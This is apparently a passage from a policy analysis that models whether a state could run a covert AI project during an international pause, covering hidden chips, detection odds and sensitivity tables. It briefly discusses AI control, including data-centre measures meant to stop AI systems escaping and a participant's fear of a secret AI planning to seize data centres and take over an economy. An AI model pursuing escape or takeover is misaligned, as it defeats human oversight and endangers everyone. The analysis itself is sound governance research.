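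In Plan A's scenario, such tools make the governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Nobody has yet shown that a lie detector can work against trained officials whose state wants them to pass. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology, and the AI Futures Project wants it developed openly so that no single government can control it.

AI may also make detection harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future (2026)*, an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. Counterintelligence services might also use AI to predict where spies will meet those sources. More data would produce more false alarms, and the sources best able to resolve them would be harder to reach.

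Tools that improve detection help only if they arrive in time. If they arrived after three years and tripled the 2.9% monthly chance of discovery, the probability that a project stayed hidden for four years would fall from 25% to about 12%. Its chance of staying hidden for the first three years would still be 35%.

Verifiers may also have to become faster as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, the time a cheater needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.61 months after a year. If detection and response together took ten months, they would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. Gan therefore suggests a deadline that tightens as the pause goes on, an earlier restart, or additional safeguards. If a monitoring device took two years to develop and engineers started only when the pause began, the catch-up time would have fallen by more than half by the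 time they finished.

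## How many months result when the pieces are combined?

The Plan A scenario includes an unusually detailed attempt to combine hidden chips, research speed and detection in one estimate. Brendan Halstead, one of the scenario's six authors, led this work, according to the website Timewell. The team used a model of AI progress together with a model of "black sites" (hidden data centres).

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already moved somewhat more than that into China by the end of 2025. Lawful AI research uses about 100 million H100e. The estimate also depends on how many new methods from that research reach the covert project.

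Scott Alexander gives the best-known result in Astral Codex Ten. If China hid as many chips as it could and used them to train the most dangerous military AI possible, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" before the AI could improve itself fast enough to give China a decisive advantage. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a second result from the scenario, that the covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough.

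The lawful projects in the scenario build superintelligence in 2040, so a covert project has to get there sooner to gain a lead. A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement reads the cheating branch as implying that the covert project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. A covert project on that schedule loses even if nobody ever finds it. Kokotajlo likewise says, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

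The odds also assume that a capable government is looking for the covert project. Alexander explains that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and cheat when it suits them. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the scenario, says in a comment quoted by Zvi that the plan is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation. That may be true of the plan as a whole, but the estimate for covert projects is more sensitive to poor implementation, because a careless government would miss more chips at the start and take longer to find them.

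### A month to train, a decade to lead

Half a million H100e could repeat the training run behind Grok 4 in about a month, but the same chips would need more than ten years to get ahead. Getting ahead takes longer because the project has to find new training methods and will try many that fail, while repeating a run uses a method that somebody else has already worked out.

The frontier's 100 million research H100e could perform about 10²⁹ FLOP a month, equivalent to 200 Grok 4 training runs, or 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year. The covert project performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so it would need 200 years to match one year of the frontier's computation.

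A 12-month lead would take 200 years if a year of progress required all that computation, and 12 months if the frontier's extra hardware had made no difference. Any estimate in between depends on an assumption about how much of the frontier's experimenting a small project could skip.

A single project could skip some of the experiments. If five rival companies had all run the same ones, it could leave out four-fifths of the total and finish in 40 years. To finish in ten, it would have to leave out 95%, either by choosing its experiments much better than the companies did or by taking results from other people.

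### An illustrative model

A simple formula turns these quantities into months. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it against a real project:

time to lead = L / (U × s^α)

L is the project's target lead, here 12 months of frontier progress at the pre-agreement pace. The hidden share s is 0.5%, U is the research speed-up from AI, and α is the compute dependence. The project starts level with the lawful frontier, which then stops advancing, as it would under the MIRI draft or during Plan A's pause.

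For detection, assume a median of 24 months, with the same chance of discovery every month, and a response that always takes 6 months. The cheater succeeds if the others still lack good evidence six months before it gains its lead. The chance of that is

e^(−0.029 × (time to lead − 6)).

In the central case, α is 0.4 and U is 2. Raising 0.005 to the power 0.4 gives 0.12, so without help from AI the project would move at 12% of the old frontier's pace. AI doubles that to 24%. A 12-month lead then takes 12 / 0.24 = 50 months. The others have until month 44 to find convincing evidence, and there is a 28% chance that they fail.

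| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dependence (α) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Research speed-up (U) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pace, compared with the old frontier | 7% | 24% | 102% |
| Months to a 12-month lead | 170 | 50 | 12 |
| Margin at the median detection time, in months | 140 | 20 | −18 |
| Cheater's chance of success | 1% | 28% | 85% |

All three cases use the same chips, search and response, so their results differ only because of α and U. A speed-up of 2 is at the upper end of what a leading company probably gets from AI today. A speed-up of 5 would need AI that does nearly all the research. No study has measured α directly.

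Even with a 20-month margin in the central case, the cheater wins more than a quarter of the time. In the fast case, the others would need proof within six months of the project's start, possibly before it had finished installing its chips.

### Does Plan A's estimate fit?

The critic's dates closely fit the slow case. On the same reading, superintelligence arrives in 2031 without a deal, about a year after Plan A's limits would take full effect. The covert project needs 14 years to do that year of work, so it moves at about 7% of the speed of an open race. An α of 0.5 gives the same figure. Help from AI does not affect this comparison, because the open racers would have had the same AI systems at each stage. Plan A's model may still arrive at its dates differently.

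Alexander's estimate of a decade is harder to reconcile with this. He describes a project with 3 million H100e, six times as many as in the scenario's branch. With an α of 0.5, that project would work about 2.4 times as fast, cutting the 14 years to less than six. It would take ten years only if α were about 0.66. He may have combined the larger stock of chips with the result for the smaller one.

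Plan A's estimate of a decade is also for reaching a decisive advantage, while the formula estimates the time to a 12-month lead. In the central case, ten years of secret work would produce about 29 months of progress at the old pace. The two estimates therefore agree if a decisive advantage requires a lead of about two and a half years.

With the detection and response times assumed here, a ten-year project has a 4% chance of success, consistent with the scenario's "less than 10%". But the chance rises to 10% if the median detection time is 34 months, and to 42% if it is 90 months, the median for the secret weapons programmes. Slow progress alone therefore doesn't justify the low odds in Plan A. For the odds to be that low, detection also has to be much faster than it was in the past, or the lawful projects have to reach superintelligence first.

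Uncertainty about which of the three cases is right also raises the cheater's odds. If the fast case has a one-in-ten chance of being right, it contributes 8.5 percentage points by itself. Even if the fast case were impossible, the cheater's overall chance would stay below 10% only if the slow case had at least about a two-in-three chance of being right. Anyone who accepts the formula and the 24-month median therefore has to be fairly confident in slow progress to believe Plan A's figure.

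### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a constant speed, although a covert project would probably speed up as its AI improved. If U in the central case starts at 2 and rises steadily to 4 as the project gains its lead, the time to lead falls from 50 months to 35, and the chance of success rises from 28% to 44%.

Hardware failures would lengthen the project. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half of the hidden chips failed every five years and nobody replaced them, the central case would take 57 months instead of 50. The slow case would take 57 years because the stock of chips would shrink almost as fast as the project advanced, and an even slower project may never finish.

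The formula also treats U as independent of the hidden share. But automating research makes a project more dependent on chips, so a high U should go with a high α. The fast case pairs a high U with a low α, which is plausible only if AI can replace most experiments with careful thought. With a U of 5 and an α of 0.5, the project would need 34 months instead of 12.

Perhaps the most serious fault is that the hidden share compares the project with the whole field, when a single company can be at the frontier with only part of the field's chips. Suppose five equal companies each had 20 million research H100e and learned nothing from one another. The covert project would then have 2.5% of the hardware needed to match the frontier's pace. In the central case, it would gain its lead in 26 months, with a 56% chance of success. Real companies do learn from one another, so the best figure is probably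 between 26 and 50 months.

### Staying near-human for ten years

Some readers cannot believe a delay of ten years or more. The critic who worked out the 2044 date asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work when all the research along the way is public. Another participant could not take seriously the idea that, in a world with millions of human-level AIs and public algorithms, people would still have a choice about handing over power a decade later.

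The Plan A team answered the first critic by pointing to the covert project's tiny share of the hardware. A reply to the second critic relied on control, which means keeping AI systems under restrictions they could not escape even if they tried. If control failed for AI systems as capable as top human experts, governments would have to pause at a lower level of capability. That addresses a worry about the lawful systems but does not slow down a covert project, whose owners want the AI to improve.

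The first critic's better argument is that the covert project might not have to start from the beginning. Plan A's lawful projects match top human experts by 2035 and then pause. If the covert project could get one of those systems, it would only have to "finish the last mile". On the critic's dates, that takes it about a year, from 2043 to 2044. If it stole a copy in 2035, it could therefore reach superintelligence in about 2036, well before the lawful projects do.

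Plan A publishes methods but keeps model weights secret, and its data centres would be hard to steal from. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. These measures are meant to keep AI systems from escaping, but they would also stop a government from removing a model from its own country's data centres, as long as foreign inspectors kept watch. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on the searches as well as on the count of hidden chips, because one successful theft would save the cheater about eight years.

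### Rediscovering forbidden methods

Another objection is that Plan A would have regulators restrain the development of more efficient algorithms, but a secret project could ignore the rules and rediscover whatever they forbid. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion quotes Romeo Dean, who led the plan's verification research, as conceding in a podcast that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulators, because making companies publish their work may not discourage them enough. The strongest restraint on lawful research would therefore not apply to a secret project.

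The shortage of chips would still slow it down, since rediscovering a method takes experiments. The formula already includes this slowdown but omits methods that arrive from outside.

Algorithmic advances made outside a covert project could matter a great deal to it. Another participant doubts that regulators can slow algorithmic progress by more than half, since officials would take months to notice a new technique and agree on a response, while companies copied it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better methods accounted for slightly more than half of frontier progress. If those methods improved at half the old pace, they would still give a covert project about 0.27 months of progress every month without any work of its own.

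Access to newly published methods would shorten the slow case from 170 months to 35 during a pause, when rivals could not use those methods to build stronger systems. The cheater's chance of success would rise from 1% to 43%. These figures assume that every published method works on the hidden chips, which overstates the cheater's progress if many gains appear only at large scale. But even a fraction of the published methods would add more than the project discovers on its own in the slow case. If discovering methods depends on compute as heavily as in the slow case, keeping new methods from the project matters more than finding the last few hidden chips.

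### Cheating to slow a rival

The reader who quoted the 10% figure does not accept that it would deter China. The reader argues on the AI Futures Project's blog that "slowing America could be a goal in itself", so China would gain from signing the deal and running a covert project even if the project failed. The reader concludes that this outcome is much more likely than 10%.

The scenario's 10% is the chance that a covert project succeeds, while the reader is talking about the chance that China starts one, which could be high even if success is unlikely. But the agreement itself slows America, so China would get that benefit by signing and complying. A covert project adds a chance of winning outright and a risk that its discovery ends the deal and restarts the American programme.

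That risk is more serious for a country that is behind. Alexander argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. If the United States caught China cheating and resumed AI development at full speed, China would be back in that race with fewer friends. The United States, as the leader, would have less to fear from a return to open competition, so the same odds of discovery might deter it less.

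Whether a covert project is worth trying depends on the stakes as well as the chance of success. According to the scenario, a chance below 10% makes it not worth trying. But even at 10%, cheating has a positive expected gain if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. At the central case's 28%, the gain has to be only about 2.6 times the loss. A government that expected only sanctions if it failed and permanent supremacy if it succeeded might accept either gamble.

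Participants in the AI Futures Project discussion disagree about whether fear of AI would change this. One expects that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to build a superintelligence secretly. Another replies that frightened governments would set the ceiling lower, and each would still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. The second argument seems stronger for small violations, because the cheater can tell itself that the AI is still safe. The first is stronger close to superintelligence, because a government that doubts it can control such a system has little reason to build one, even secretly.

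### The same estimate under a shutdown

The Plan A team has also sketched how a covert project might fare under "Plan S", a near-complete shutdown of AI development. One participant proposed a version in which governments would destroy many existing chips and the machines that make them. In reply, the team imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips. By 2040, that project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as in 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that.

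A tenfold to hundredfold gain over ten years is 26% to 58% a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier gains sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the project progresses at 13% to 26% of the frontier's pace. For 100,000 H100e, the formula's central case gives a similar pace, 13%, and a 12-month lead after 95 months.

The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry was less worried, putting the chance that spies would uncover such a project at more than 70% and expecting the other side to bomb it. If that 70% applies to the whole decade, it implies a median detection time of nearly six years. A project that needed 95 months would then have about a 40% chance of gaining its lead if the other side took six months to respond. If the median detection time were 24 months, the chance would be 8%.

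A lead would also be worth less after a shutdown than under Plan A. In a world without advanced chips and robots, a cheater would have to build factories before its AI could give it much physical power, and other countries could see the construction. Under Plan A, the chips and robots would already exist. The same participant fears that a secretly built AI could plan how to seize a few per cent of the lawful data centres and take over an economy full of machines. So a cheater may be less likely to gain a lead under Plan A, but could use it faster.

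### How certain the authors are

The team remains substantially uncertain, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They think further work could improve the analysis a good deal. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the team replied that it isn't "obvious either way how it would go" for the project under Plan S.

Plan A expresses more confidence about how its scenario ends, because lie detectors and AI auditors are available by then. It says that even without those tools the others would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e, but it is less certain of this.

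The timing of the deal matters too. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over the coding at AI companies, and the team thinks covert projects look manageable with that start date. It would worry much more about a deal that began after AI could take over the coding, because a cheater could then hide AI systems that already speed up research on the deal's first day.

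## Which assumptions change the answer most?

In the central case, a covert project needs 50 months to gain a 12-month lead and has a 28% chance of gaining it before the other parties stop the project. Each row of the table varies one input, from the value that most helps the other parties to the value that most helps the cheater, and keeps the other five at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Months to lead | Cheater's chance of success |
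|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up (U) | 2 | 1 to 10 | 100 to 10 | 7% to 89% |
| Median detection time | 24 months | 12 to 60 months | 50 | 8% to 60% |
| Required lead (L) | 12 months | 24 to 6 months | 100 to 25 | 7% to 58% |
| Hidden share (s) | 0.5% | 0.2% to 2.8% | 72 to 25 | 15% to 58% |
| Compute dependence (α) | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.3 | 85 to 29 | 10% to 51% |
| Response time | 6 months | 0 to 12 months | 50 | 24% to 33% |

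The range for the hidden share comes from Plan A's estimate that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Both figures double here, to 0.2% and 2.8%, because only about half of the world's AI computing power goes to research. A tenfold speed-up would require AI that does nearly all the research. The other ranges are judgements about what is plausible.

### Why extra chips help less than faster research

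Time to lead is L / (U × s^α), so doubling the speed-up or halving the required lead cuts it in half, to 25 months in the central case. Doubling the hidden chips makes the project only 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as fast, so it still needs 38 months. Doubling its speed with chips alone would take 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as many chips. This would be 2.8 million H100e, the top of Plan A's range.

The same damping reduces the effect of errors in chip counts. The upper bound of Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China is about 5.5 times the lower bound. With α at 0.4, an error that large changes the time to lead by only about a factor of two.

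Errors in α itself change the answer more, especially for small projects. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 nearly triples the time to lead at a hidden share of 0.5%, but only doubles it at 2.8%.

### How firm is the ranking?

Research speed-up comes first in the table largely because its range is so wide. If the range were only 1 to 3, as seems plausible for a covert project in the next few years, the cheater's chance would run from 7% to 45%. Speed-up would then fall to fifth place, ahead of only response time.

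By contrast, the range for compute dependence, 0.3 to 0.5, is narrow for a quantity that nobody has measured. With a range of 0.25 to 0.75, the time to lead would run from 23 months to more than 26 years, and the cheater's chance would run from 62% to almost zero. Compute dependence would then rank second among the assumptions that change the answer most.

Changing every input by the same proportion avoids having to choose a range for each one, but it ranks the inputs differently. Halving α raises the cheater's chance from 28% to 72%. The chance rises to 58% if the speed-up doubles, 53% if the median detection time doubles, 40% if the hidden chips double, and 33% if the response time doubles. However, the same proportional change may be likely for one input and nearly impossible for another.

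So the order in the table is not a finding about the world, but two results hold under all these changes. No single input determines the answer, and a few months of response time make little difference while the project is slow.

Gan provides the closest published comparison, although his model estimates how long two countries would keep paying for the monitoring that makes a pause hold. The growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring affect his result most. In his baseline, cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the baseline period shrinks to 10.9 months. Lengthening the final stretch of AI progress from 18 months to 36 hardly changes the result.

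The table omits growth in computing power because a hidden stock of chips can hardly grow, but such growth would matter a great deal if the cheater misused its declared data centres. Gan also has to assume how strongly research depends on computing power, and his value corresponds to an α of 0.5, at the slow end of the range used here.

### The starting date

Several of these inputs depend on how good AI is when the agreement begins. Plan A's deal starts about a year before AI automates coding. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argues that covert projects would be much more worrying after that point, and that a deal starting well before Plan A's would be even better.

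AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) describes a similar milestone, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. It predicts that such a system would speed up AI progress substantially. A cheater without one when the agreement begins has to build it with hidden chips.

Suppose a covert project wants 12 months of progress beyond automated coding, and its speed-up is 2 before that point and 5 after it. If the agreement freezes the frontier just as coding is automated, the project needs 20 months and has a 67% chance of success. If the agreement begins a year earlier, the project must first make the last year of progress toward automated coding by itself, which takes 50 months. It then needs 70 months in total, and its chance of success falls to 16%.

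Assuming that the speed-up jumps suddenly from 2 to 5 exaggerates the difference. If it rose steadily during that last year of progress, the project would need 51 months and have a 28% chance. Even so, signing a year later would save the cheater 31 months.

A later start would also mean more chips to hide, and it would leave less work between the starting models and superintelligence, so a smaller lead might be enough.

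The main technical advantage of waiting is more time to build monitoring devices. But in this example, the median detection time would have to fall from 24 months to between 5 and 8 months to make up for a year's delay. Devices that monitor declared data centres are unlikely to speed up the detection of hidden ones that much.

Larsen accepts that an agreement may be politically easier later, once AI has affected the world more and governments are willing to take unusual steps. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks getting a pause in place within two years would take "a political miracle". Governments may therefore become willing to sign only after the best time has passed.

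That time may also come sooner than the scenario assumes. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029. If he is right, the scenario's 2029 deal would begin around or after the time AI automates coding, without the year of protection the scenario assumes.

### Inputs that move together

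Changing one input at a time misses some important connections between inputs. For example, a larger covert project is faster but easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders could detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody actively concealed them, but that detection gets much worse below that size. Larger sites can also escape detection if they are concealed.

Smaller projects have a similar advantage with electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for a site with 100,000 H100s. A government could conceivably power such a site without the public grid.

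In the table, raising the hidden share to 2.8% gives the cheater a 58% chance, but this would fall to 33% if the larger project also halved the median detection time to 12 months. A project with 100,000 H100e has only an 8% chance at the central detection time. If its small size raised the median detection time to 60 months, its chance would be 36%, higher than the chance for the project five times its size.

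The median break-even point is about 49 months. A cheater that expected a smaller project to stay hidden longer than that would do better to use fewer chips. Governments should therefore not assume that a covert project will use every chip its owner could hide.

Research speed-up and compute dependence probably rise together, because AI workers need chips. With a speed-up of 10, the time to lead is 10 months when α is 0.4, but 17 months when α is 0.5. The cheater's chance falls from 89% to 73%, so the most alarming row of the table becomes less alarming, but the danger remains.

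### When response time becomes decisive

In the central case, the others have 44 months to discover the project in time if they take six months to respond, and 50 months if they respond instantly. In the fast case, where the project needs only 12 months, an instant response gives them 12 months instead of six. This would reduce the cheater's chance of success from 85% to 71%, about as much as halving the median detection time would.

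Neither improvement would be enough. In the fast case, keeping the cheater's chance of gaining its lead below 10% would require a median detection time of less than two months if the response took six months, or three and a half months if the response were instant. If the response took a full year, the cheater would gain its lead even if the others had proof on the first day.

Response time comes last in the table partly because its range stops at 12 months. If the response took 71 months, as military action against Iran did, a covert project in the central case would certainly gain its lead, no matter how good detection was.

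Governments can sometimes detect cheating sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but their response may then take longer. Suppose they accept evidence that arrives after a median of 18 months instead of 24, but their allies dispute it, so the response takes 12 months instead of six. Accepting the weaker evidence lowers the cheater's chance of success from 28% to 23% in the central case, but guarantees success in the fast case.

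In Gan's model, a one-month delay in responding also ends cooperation under an agreement about four months sooner, and a two-month delay ends it eight months sooner. Agreeing on the response in advance is therefore worth more than its place in the table suggests.

### What governments can change

Governments have most control over the starting date, the search for covert projects and the response. They can also reduce the hidden share. If inspectors found half the hidden chips and the project continued with the rest, the cheater's chance would fall from 28% to 18%. Halving the median detection time would reduce it to 8%. But finding half the chips might well expose the project, which would matter more than the lost computing power.

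Keeping methods away from a cheater may be as useful as restricting its hardware. In Gan's model, a follower initially makes about four-fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods. Halving the rate at which it absorbs them adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. The four-fifths share results from how Gan fitted the model, so setting a budget by these figures would be unwise.

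Nobody has shown how much a given amount of spending would shorten the time to detection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks its 28 methods by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks, which include privacy and the research each method still needs. Governments could get better evidence by secretly setting up a harmless test site and timing how long inspectors took to find it. The test would still underestimate detection time if the people hiding the site had less time and money than a real cheater.

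### What research can measure

Compute dependence (α) is probably the most useful thing to measure. An AI company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare how quickly they improve its training methods. Holding the cheater's chance of success to about 10% would require a median detection time of 24 months if α is 0.5, but seven months if it is 0.3. Negotiators need to know which value is closer to the truth before they can sensibly set a standard for inspections.

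Such an experiment would need teams far smaller than a whole company, because a covert project has less than a hundredth of the frontier's research hardware. It would also have to last long enough for the teams to use up the ideas they started with. Research speed-up also needs to be measured regularly, since a 2026 figure may be badly out of date by the time an agreement begins.

Company records could narrow the range of estimates for hidden chips, but a cheater could also misuse declared chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that Plan A gives numbers for how much computing power its auditors would verify, but not for how much forbidden research a cheater could disguise inside the monitored channels. He thinks researchers could put an upper limit on that amount.

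### What remains a judgement

No experiment can establish how large a lead has to be to matter. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, if it waits and restarts on schedule. The follower therefore wins only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage.

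The size of the lead assumed to be decisive can also determine whether an agreement is possible at all. In Gan's model, cooperation between two countries that start level is supportable until month 22.8 if a decisive lead takes 18 months of full-speed progress, and until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. If six months is enough, cooperation is never supportable.

Governments must also decide what chance of failure they can accept. In Gan's model, monitoring only has to be strong enough to make cheating not worth the risk. At that level, a secret project that went ahead anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in his example is willing to pay for.
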